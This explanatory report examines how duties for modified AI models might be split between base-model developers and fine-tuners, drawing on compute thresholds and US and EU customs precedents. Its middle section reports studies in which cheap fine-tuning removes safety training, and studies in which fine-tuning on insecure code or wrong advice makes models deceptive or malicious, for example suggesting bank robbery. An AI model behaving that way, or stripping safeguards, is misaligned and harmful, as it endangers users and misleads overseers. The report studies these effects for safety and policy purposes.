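# Who is responsible for a modified AI model: base model developers, fine-tuners and distillers

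## What happens to a base model after release, and who is involved?

A base model is a general-purpose AI model that people adapt for their own purposes. Most AI models in use today come from one. A company trains a large model at great cost and releases it, and then hospitals, banks, start-ups and hobbyists change it, for example by training it further on medical text, compressing it until it fits on a laptop, or blending it with another model. The organisation that trained the base model is the upstream developer. Anyone else who changes it is a modifier ("downstream modifier" in EU documents). When a changed model turns out to be dangerous or hurts someone, it is often unclear which of them should have tested it, who should have warned the users, and who should pay. Lawmakers have faced this problem before with imported goods, rebuilt machines, converted aircraft and translated novels,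 and now face it with AI.

### Weights, training and access

Software splits a text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and a language model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The result depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the calculation multiplies its inputs by.

Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token in real text, and a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, a stage known as pretraining. Most developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, with no separate mechanism protecting it.

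An upstream developer can offer the finished model through an API (application programming interface). The weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests and get answers. The developer can log what customers do, cut off their access, or withdraw the model. Some developers also sell fine-tuning this way. The customer supplies the data, the developer runs the training, and the modified model stays on the developer's servers.

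When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the files and run or change the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open weights are less than open source in the usual sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source AI. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines five years of downloads from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public library of AI models, and finds that the share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. So someone who modifies a model usually has all its weights but knows little about the data used to train it, which matters for any duty to assess its risks.

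### From prompts to new models

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the common ways of customising a model from low to high. Methods at the low end leave the model's weights unchanged. A company might write a standing instruction (a prompt) that precedes every user's question, or adjust a setting such as "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and adds them to the prompt. A hospital might use this to connect a model to its own treatment guidelines. Even these light changes can do harm: in one of Hacker and Holweg's scenarios, a maintenance assistant built on an unchanged base model retrieves an outdated manual and puts workers in danger.

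Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes the model. Using a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, costs less than retraining all the weights. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To adapt one such matrix, W, the modifier freezes it and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 8,192 by 8,192 and the adapter has "rank" 16, W holds about 67 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The modifier can share the adapter as a small separate file, which can't be used without the base model, or add it permanently into the weights.

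Full fine-tuning updates all the weights and produces a complete new set. The data may be worked examples of good answers, or people's ratings of the model's attempts. Continued pretraining repeats the original training procedure, predicting the next token in raw text, on a large new body of text, for example in a language that the base model handles badly. There is no sharp line between it and fine-tuning, but in practice people use the term when the data is a large amount of raw text.

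Quantization is one of the most common changes, but it is hard to place on this scale. The modifier stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to run on a good desktop computer. Quantization usually needs no training data and is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights. The models need the same internal layout, and they usually derive from the same base model. Merging takes almost no computing power, but the result can differ a lot from each of the original models.

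Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. Hacker and Holweg put distillation at the top of their scale.

The methods are listed roughly by how far removed the new model is from the old one. They are not ranked by effort, as merging shows, or by danger.

### How many derived models there are

Hugging Face's *Models*, the site's live catalogue, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. A very large number of these, though not all, derive from someone else's work. The biggest family descends from Qwen, a series of open-weight models by the Chinese company Alibaba. In its spring report on open models, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives. By August, Hugging Face's count was 151,448, compared with 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, according to the summer report, as quoted by the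 analyst firm Constellation Research. Developers were adding between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day. The autumn edition puts the total above 170,000, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

Alibaba claimed a much higher figure in August, more than 300,000 derivatives, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The gap probably reflects different definitions. Hugging Face's spring count also rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. There is no agreed definition of a derived model, even among the people who run Hugging Face, and a law that attaches duties to derived models would need one.

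Most of these models get little use. The number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, but 85.6% have fewer than 200 total downloads, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. These figures come from the summer report, as cited in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. A rule that covered every derived model would mostly apply to models that few people use.

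Some of the most popular files on Hugging Face are modified versions of other developers' models. On one day in October, the site's catalogue showed 117,000 downloads for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's own upload of a new model, and 1.38 million for a compressed version from an outside research group. Three of the thirty models on the catalogue's front page that day had "uncensored" in their names, and two of those had passed 1.7 million downloads each.

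*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the parent and child links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The deepest lineages reach nearly 40 generations, though many families are shallow, with many direct children and few grandchildren. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 is a small example, with 147 models over five generations. IBM's base model has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own. Merges complicate these lineages because a merged model has several parents, but Laufer and colleagues found them considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative.

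The map shows only the links that modifiers chose to record, so the true chains are probably longer and more complex. Documentation also tends to shrink along the chain, so someone who picks up a model several generations down may have little information about it. The main document for a model on Hugging Face is its model card, which describes the model's purpose, performance and risks. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have a card with wording that marks it as automatically generated.

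### The people in the chain and their duties

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as any actor that modifies another actor's foundation model (the paper's term for a base model). The definition counts "scaffolding", software built around a model without changing its weights, as modification. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations and are spread across the globe. They are often under a different government from the original model's developer. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in early 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

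Many people who modify models have no product or customer in mind. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage well-known base models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek at 9.6%. The account republishes other developers' models in compressed form. It matters whether someone who compresses and re-uploads a model is a developer or closer to a distributor, because many people get their models this way.

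Deployers, the organisations that use a model in their work, are further down the chain, followed by the people whom the model's output affects. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a company that builds a tool to check lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The company buys a voice recognition model from a second company, so that doctors can dictate their comments, and sells the combined product to a hospital, which uses it on patients. The medicines regulator has assessed the tool. The data protection authority and the inspectorate of care providers may each want to see documents about the models inside it, but the hospital can supply only what it has received from the companies further up the chain.

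Responsibility for a model involves four kinds of duty. Documentation means recording how a model was made, what it can do and where it fails, and giving that record to regulators and the next user. Risk assessment and mitigation means testing the model for dangerous behaviour and reducing any that appears. Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone seriously wrong. Reports also need to reach companies further up the supply chain because, as Brown points out, the supplier who can fix a fault is often not the company that notices it. The last duty is to pay for harm. Hacker and Holweg treat it separately because compliance with safety rules and liability for an injury are different legal questions, so a company can meet all its regulator's requirements and still owe a victim compensation.

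These duties need not all fall on the same party. Developers and modifiers can each lack something needed for a proper risk assessment. According to Williams and colleagues, upstream developers are unlikely to predict every change that others will make to their models, while a modifier may lack the access or information to understand the risks of its own change.

### Measuring the size of a change

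Regulators who want to treat large and small changes differently need some measure of size, and the one they have mostly reached for is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6PD

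Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, because the model multiplies its input by each weight and adds the result to a running sum. Working backwards from the error to find how each weight should change takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For models that use only some of their weights on each token ("mixture-of-experts" models), P counts only the weights in use.

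Take an imaginary open-weight model, base model A, with 70 billion parameters. Its upstream developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A company that supplies software to hospitals downloads A. It fine-tunes all the weights on 1 billion tokens of discharge letters and radiology reports, and sells the result as an assistant that drafts notes for doctors:

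6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 0.007% of the compute that went into A. The number of parameters is the same in both lines, so the share is 1 billion tokens divided by 15 trillion. With a low-rank adapter the share would be smaller still, because training can skip calculating changes to the frozen weights, which brings the compute closer to 4PD than 6PD. Either way, the supplier's compute is far below a third of the original, the European Commission's indicative threshold for when a modifier takes on a provider's duties.

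Suppose the assistant leaves a dangerous drug interaction out of a note, and a patient is harmed. The supplier can describe its own billion tokens in detail but knows almost nothing about the other 15 trillion. The developer of A has never heard of the supplier. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the unmodified base model for such cases and running the same input through both versions. If only A handles the note correctly, they would generally attribute the fault to the customisation. This is a sensible first test, but it will not settle every case, because a light fine-tune can also expose a weakness that A already had.

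Two opposite rules could apply to the supplier. Under the first, any safety duties attached to A bind everyone who builds on it, however small their change, so the supplier takes them on even if its change is only 0.007%. Under the second, the duties stay with A's upstream developer when others make small changes, and pass to the modifier once a change is large enough.

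## How much can a modification change a model's risk?

A rule that moves duties to the modifier once a change is large enough works only if larger changes bring larger risks. Researchers have tested this fairly directly since 2025, and the link between the size of a change and its risk is weak, especially for small modifications.

A modification can add capabilities that make a model able to do new kinds of harm, weaken the safeguards that the upstream developer built in, or change the model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. A modifier may cause any of these by accident. For example, Williams and colleagues point out that a legitimate improvement in capability can also be useful for doing harm.

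### Capability from very little data

In early 2025, *LIMO* and *s1* tested how few examples a model needs to become good at reasoning. *LIMO* fine-tuned a model on 817 worked examples, and it scored 57.1% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, and 94.8% on MATH, a standard set of problems. It beat earlier fine-tuned models that had used about a hundred times as much data. *s1* took a similar approach, using 1,000 examples selected from 59,000 candidates.

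Suppose someone did the same to base model A, with solutions averaging 10,000 tokens and ten passes through the set. They would train it on about 82 million tokens, or 0.0005% of the 15 trillion that A's developer used.

*LIMO* argues that the pretrained model already had the mathematical knowledge and that the examples only taught it to reason at length. If so, a small dataset can bring out what a model learned in pretraining but can't add much to it. Mathematics may also be unusually favourable, because mathematical knowledge is widely available on the internet and correct answers are easy to check. Skills that depend on laboratory experience may be harder to bring out.

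Researchers knew about the mismatch between compute and capability before these results. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that changes after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They nevertheless advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They argued that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance ("scaling laws") describe pretraining, and that remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be a huge burden. They also argued that fine-tuning used little compute, usually around 1% of the amount used for pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model that reached 200%.

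### Post-training is no longer always small

That last argument is weaker than it used to be. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, in which OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Since then, developers have increasingly given pretrained models large amounts of reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. According to *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, reinforcement learning used little compute at first and has grown since late 2024.

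SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. If that is right, a regulator that counted only pretraining compute would have given all of these models the same number. It is harder to tell how fast reinforcement learning has grown. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that there is little data on its scaling, and that it has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

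Those companies were training their own models further. The best figures for a company modifying someone else's model come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. In March 2026, users found traces of another model in Cursor's new Composer 2, and the company confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's.

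Cursor followed with Composer 2.5 in May, again starting from the same Kimi weights. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, or nearly six times the compute used for the base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the training as further pretraining on a large code dataset, followed by reinforcement learning in a simulated version of Cursor's tool.

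So Heim and Koessler's figure of 1% no longer holds as a general rule, though it is still far too high for most modifiers. The hospital supplier's fine-tune, for example, used 0.007% of the original compute. Modifications now use anywhere from a tiny fraction of the original compute to several times as much, and a compute threshold would cover Composer but miss a modification like *LIMO*.

### Safeguards, and what an upstream developer can do about them

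Cheap further training can weaken the safeguards a developer trains into a model. Anyone who publishes a model's weights should therefore expect versions without them, and should consider how dangerous those versions would be.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI modified it to estimate what a skilled and well-funded adversary could get out of it in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Overall, these worst-case versions fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level. In biology, that level means real help for novices in creating known biological threats. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the worst-case versions did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek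 R1. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

These results call for some caution because OpenAI was judging its own product. However, the team tried to get the most out of gpt-oss and didn't do the same for the rival open models, so gpt-oss probably added even less risk than the scores suggest. The assessment also covers only the training techniques of mid-2025, and people will still be able to download the weights when better techniques exist.

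Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after pretraining lasted less than a tenth as long.

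Those 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion in the original training, a far larger share than *LIMO*-style fine-tuning would need. A modifier needs very little compute to make a model share knowledge it has but withholds, whereas adding knowledge the model lacks takes data and computing time. How well compute indicates risk therefore depends partly on what the upstream developer did before release.

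This has serious limits. Filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool retrieves. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that the company had filtered out hazardous biology text and roughly halved several biology-related datasets, but the model did no worse on biology than o4-mini, which had not had the same cuts. Both results can be right, because halving the data falls far short of removing the subject.

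### Behaviour that nobody asked for

A modifier can also make a model more harmful without training it on any dangerous subject. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

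How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had chosen because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The controls matter more for judging how much a modification can change a model's risk. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching did not show it either.

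Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, found the same effect outside code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Only the incorrect answers produced misalignment, and they did so in every field. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so a modifier who only skims the data may miss the problem.

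The team also mixed good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code examples were bad. A hospital supplier's records will contain mistakes, but they should contain far fewer than that. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the original insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues think the cause lies partly in pretraining. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text, some of them malicious, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the internal patterns associated with the malicious ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced such patterns in four open-weight models to web text about villains and domination. If this account is right, the base model developer contributes to the harmful behavior through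 pretraining, and the modifier triggers it.

Later experiments found very different rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, who are critical of the field, got 5.88% and 4.52% from two non-malicious datasets of unusual tastes, one aesthetic and one scatological. They also show that the measured rate can shift a lot when a different AI model grades the same answers.

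The effect also depends on the base model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models twice on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Across all the models tested, larger ones tended to be more affected. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 open models became misaligned.

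They also found that misalignment from training on code usually appeared late. By step 8 of 40, after about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Stopping early avoided the problem in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned, but it never did so when the training data was medical advice.

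In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published a more careful comparison of eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour and expressed each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 50% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and a rise from 10% to 20% gives 0.11. A score of 1 would mean the fine-tuned model misbehaves every time.

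| Model | Average change, all behaviours | Change in deception | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
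| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Size has no clear relation to the average change, but this does not necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose correlation came mostly from models larger than any in the table. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability rather than a change in behaviour. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may not mean that the model is robust, because its design is unusual and the team's low-rank adapters leave much of it unchanged. Another kind of fine-tuning might have a larger effect. The team ran each combination only once and used AI models as judges.

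For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model with the same prompts and settings but good answers, and these controls barely changed. A compute threshold, however low, can't separate a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one when both used practically the same compute.

### What each party could have known

An upstream developer can foresee that some modifiers will remove its model's safeguards, and it can test before release how dangerous the model would be without them. It can also test for capabilities that training on a small dataset might bring out. These tests are less useful when a modifier adds a lot of training. Moonshot, for example, could hardly have measured in advance what Cursor would get from training with several times the original compute.

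Responsibility for emergent misalignment is harder to divide. The developer could run tests like those of Domingues and colleagues to find out how susceptible its model is, and warn modifiers. More specific predictions may become possible. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But with open weights, the developer never sees the modifier's data or the finished model, so only the modifier can check whether a particular fine-tune went wrong. The same applies to someone who distills a model, since *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a student model can pick up misalignment even from filtered lists of numbers generated by its teacher.

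It is hard to check whether a modification has made a model riskier. In the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions from the original experiment, yet became measurably more discriminatory. A modifier who ran only this best-known test would have missed the change. Wang and colleagues could detect a warning sign inside GPT-4o when 5% of the training data was bad and ordinary tests still found no problem, but they had tools and access that few modifiers have. Customers who fine-tune through an API may have even less access. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that OpenAI's service does not give these customers the intermediate versions they would need to find a safe point to stop training.

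Compute is still useful for judging the largest modifications. A modifier that uses as much as Cursor did has probably made a model that needs its own testing, and can probably afford to test it. Below that level, compute is of very little use for judging risk. The hospital supplier's tiny share of compute is no evidence that its assistant is safe, and the supplier would have to test it on unrelated questions as well as medical ones to find out. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter, followed by tests of what the model can do.

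## When does customs law say that a processed good has become a new one?

For well over a century, judges in customs cases have been deciding whether a changed good is a new one, mostly without a numerical measure like compute to guide them. Their decisions form one of the longest legal records on this question. The cases involve ordinary goods such as corks, shoes and flashlights, and the two sides usually disagree about the country of origin. In *Substantial Transformation*, Peterson compares origin to a passport. Origin can determine whether a good may enter a country, what duty the importer pays, how the good must be labeled and whether a government agency may buy it.

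When people in several countries have worked on a good, US law treats it as a product of the last country where it underwent a substantial transformation, meaning processing that gave it a new name, character or use. Congress has written origin rules for textiles and clothing, but for most other goods it has left the courts to decide case by case.

### From corks to flashlights

The wording of the test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in Anheuser-Busch Brewing Association v. United States (1908). The brewery had imported corks, then cleaned and coated them so that they would seal beer bottles without spoiling the beer. It exported the beer and asked for a refund of the duty on the corks, which the law allowed for imported materials used to manufacture something in the United States. The Court refused because manufacture required a new article "having a distinctive name, character or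 use", and a treated cork was still a cork. A quantized model is much like the treated cork, because it has been prepared for particular conditions but people use it for the same things as before.

In United States v. Gibson-Thomsen (1940), an appeals court applied the test to labels. An American company imported wooden blocks marked "Japan", drilled holes in them and inserted bristles, which destroyed the marking. The court held that the hairbrushes and toothbrushes needed no Japanese mark, because the wood had become part of a new article with a new name, character and use. Peterson points out that the work was simple. It was enough that the brushes had a use that the blocks and bristles lacked.

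On this reasoning, even a tiny fine-tune could produce a new article if it gave the model a new use. The hospital supplier could argue that an assistant for doctors is a different product from base model A, but A could probably already draft a discharge letter, if not a very good one, whereas a wooden block can't be used as a toothbrush.

Later rulings were less favourable to the company making the change. In Uniroyal v. United States (1982), an American company attached outer soles to leather shoe uppers imported from Indonesia that were otherwise complete. The US Court of International Trade held that the upper was already the essence of the shoe. Attaching a sole took far less time and money than making the upper, which remained recognisable afterwards. By the same reasoning, most fine-tunes would not count as new products. The supplier's training used 0.007% of the compute that went into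 A, and the resulting model has A's structure and nearly all of its abilities.

In *National Hand Tool Corp. v. United States* (1992), the same court considered parts for mechanics' tools that arrived from Taiwan in their final shape. Workers in the United States hardened the parts with heat, plated them and assembled them. The heat changed the metal's internal structure, but the court found no change in name, character or use, since a socket for turning nuts was the same thing before and after. The court also refused to rely on the value added in the United States, because a measure based on costs plus profits would give different results for importers who sold their goods at different prices.

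Fine-tuning resembles hardening steel. It changes the values of the weights but not their number or arrangement, so a court looking for a change of form would find none. The comparison is weaker on use, because the Taiwanese manufacturer had decided what each part was for, while the developer of a general-purpose model leaves its use largely open.

Predetermined use mattered even more in Energizer Battery v. United States (2016). According to GW Thompson Law's *Court of International Trade Construes “Substantial Transformation” for Government Procurement Purposes*, this was the first time the court considered the test under the Trade Agreements Act, which limits many federal purchases to products of the United States or of approved countries. Energizer assembled a military flashlight in Vermont from about 50 components, nearly all of them Chinese. The court held that this was not a substantial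 transformation, because each component already had its intended use when it arrived and the assembly was too simple to change that. A company that connects an unmodified model to a search tool and a set of prompts would have the same difficulty showing that it had made a new product.

As Peterson recounts, the court itself later objected in Cyber Power Systems v. United States that manufacturers always buy parts for some purpose, so hardly any assembly could pass a test based on predetermined use. It also called the meaning of "sufficiently complex" assembly "a bit of a mystery". In Pleasure-Way Industries v. United States (2018), an appeals court gave great weight to a change of name. A company had sent panel vans to Canada for conversion and wanted the duty treatment for goods sent abroad for repair or alteration. The court refused, largely because the vans had come back as "recreational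 vehicles". These decisions are hard to reconcile, and a lawyer could find a precedent for either side of almost any argument about a fine-tuned model.

### Programming a chip and building software

The closest precedent for AI is the US Court of International Trade's 1982 decision in *Data General Corp. v. United States*. Data General, a computer manufacturer, imported blank programmable read-only memory chips (PROMs). Its engineers programmed them in the United States by breaking or fusing connections inside each chip, and the company then sent them abroad to be assembled onto circuit boards. When it imported the boards, it sought a duty allowance for American components. The allowance depended on whether programming the foreign chips had made them American products.

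The US Court of International Trade rejected the government's argument that programming was only a finishing touch. The government had contrasted programming, a single quick operation, with making a chip, which took 11 or 13 steps and about 320 hours. The court reasoned that copying a pattern from a master chip might be quick, but an experienced engineer needed a lot of time to design the pattern and produce the master. It also noted that many of the 320 hours did not count against Data General, because they were spent making the silicon wafers in the United States.

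A change in any one of name, character or use would have been enough, and the court found support for all three. Once programmed, a PROM could not be programmed again, so it was no longer a PROM. Its connections had physically changed, and the pattern they formed was the "essence" of the article. A blank chip had no use except to be programmed.

A model's weights are a stored pattern too, and someone who fine-tunes a model rewrites part of it. *Data General* also helps the modifier because the court counted the skill behind the programming as well as the time the machine took. Training on the 817 examples in *LIMO* took very little compute, but the researchers had to know which examples to choose. A customs court could give them credit for that knowledge, which a compute threshold doesn't measure.

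However, fine-tuning differs from programming a PROM in two important ways. A blank PROM does nothing, while a base model already works, so pretraining is the better equivalent of programming the chip, and fine-tuning is more like editing a program that someone else has written. The PROM was also practically impossible to reprogram, whereas anyone with a model's weights can train them again. If the supplier fine-tunes with a low-rank adapter and keeps it as a separate file, deleting the file restores base model A exactly.

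US Customs has since had to assign an origin to software, mainly for government purchases. In the 2010s it focused on the "software build", in which engineers compile programmers' source code into object code that a computer can run. In a 2016 ruling, Customs reasoned that the build changed the name from source code to object code, the character from computer code to finished software, and the use from instructions to an executable program. A product could therefore originate in the country where it was built, even if its source code was written in another. Customs has treated loading finished software onto a device as a much smaller step, and has distinguished it from programming.

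A fine-tuned model has no obvious equivalent of the software build. Pretraining is the most plausible candidate, since it turns random numbers into a working model, and that would leave the origin with the upstream developer. Converting the weights into another file format would be a bad test, although it looks more like compiling, because an American could download a Chinese model, convert it in a few minutes and call it American.

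A 2018 ruling on a printer suggests how far customs officials may go in looking for a product's "essential" part. Workers in the United States assembled modules containing about 1,100 parts from Japan, the Philippines, China and Vietnam, and loaded firmware (the software built into a device) from Japan. Customs decided that the printer was Japanese because its main circuit board and firmware gave it its essential character. Peterson objects that the product had never existed as a printer in Japan. The essential part of a fine-tuned model would nearly always be the base weights, so on this approach most fine-tuning would not change the model's origin.

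### Fixed percentages and other numerical rules

Governments can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing more mechanical rules. A value rule requires a certain share of a good's cost or price to come from the country claimed as its origin. The United States has required 35% for duty-free imports from developing countries, and many rules in its agreement with Mexico and Canada require 50%. A tariff-shift rule requires processing to move the materials into a different heading of the international customs classification. Other rules are based on a specific process, such as sewing the main seams of a garment.

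These rules tell a company in advance what it has to do. When the United States imposed new tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, textile producers knew what they would have to move to another country, and many other manufacturers did not. But Peterson describes strange results. One tariff heading for silicones covers both the raw feedstocks and thousands of finished products, so even major processing may not change a product's heading. Under the American textile rules, a $200 down comforter can take its origin from $5 worth of unfinished fabric, although people in two other countries sewed and filled it. Negotiators from many countries began work on a common set of rules in 1995, but in 18 formal sessions over about eight years they could not agree even on the basic principles.

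The EU uses both approaches. Its general rule assigns a good to the country where it last underwent substantial and economically justified processing, but the EU also has more detailed rules for particular products. The rule for solar panels, for example, assigns a panel to the country where its solar cells were produced, not where they were assembled into a panel. The European Court of Justice upheld this rule in 2021.

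A rule based on value would work badly for open weights. The hospital supplier paid nothing for base model A, so a rule based on the supplier's costs would treat nearly all the content as the supplier's own, however little compute it used. A rule based on compute, such as the European Commission's one-third threshold, avoids this problem. Cursor did enough of the training behind Composer, measured by compute, to meet any of the percentages above.

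Companies also arrange their production around origin rules. Peterson describes manufacturers moving cutting tables and sewing work between countries after the textile rules changed. Governments sometimes want companies to move. Cyber Power had moved production from China to the Philippines after the 2018 tariffs, and the court observed in a pretrial ruling that the tariffs were meant to encourage such moves. But in *Torrington Co. v. United States* (1985), a case about tariff preferences for developing countries, the Federal Circuit noted the risk that a country outside the programme might send its goods through a member country for minimal processing.

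EU law partly guards against avoidance by requiring that processing be economically justified. Harley-Davidson moved production of motorcycles for the European market to Thailand after the EU put extra tariffs on American ones. The European Commission refused to treat the motorcycles as Thai because avoiding the tariffs had been a main reason for the move, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. A compute threshold for AI models could encourage similar avoidance. A modifier who wanted to avoid a provider's obligations could stop training just below the threshold, and one who wanted a model to no longer count as foreign could run extra training that did nothing useful. A rule about purpose might prevent some of this, but officials would have to find out why a company trained a model as it did. This was unusually easy in Harley-Davidson's case because the company had announced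 its reasons to investors.

### Chinese weights in American government work

The origin of modified models now concerns some US lawmakers. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they warn that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and the chairs expect derived models to be much harder to trace than that equipment.

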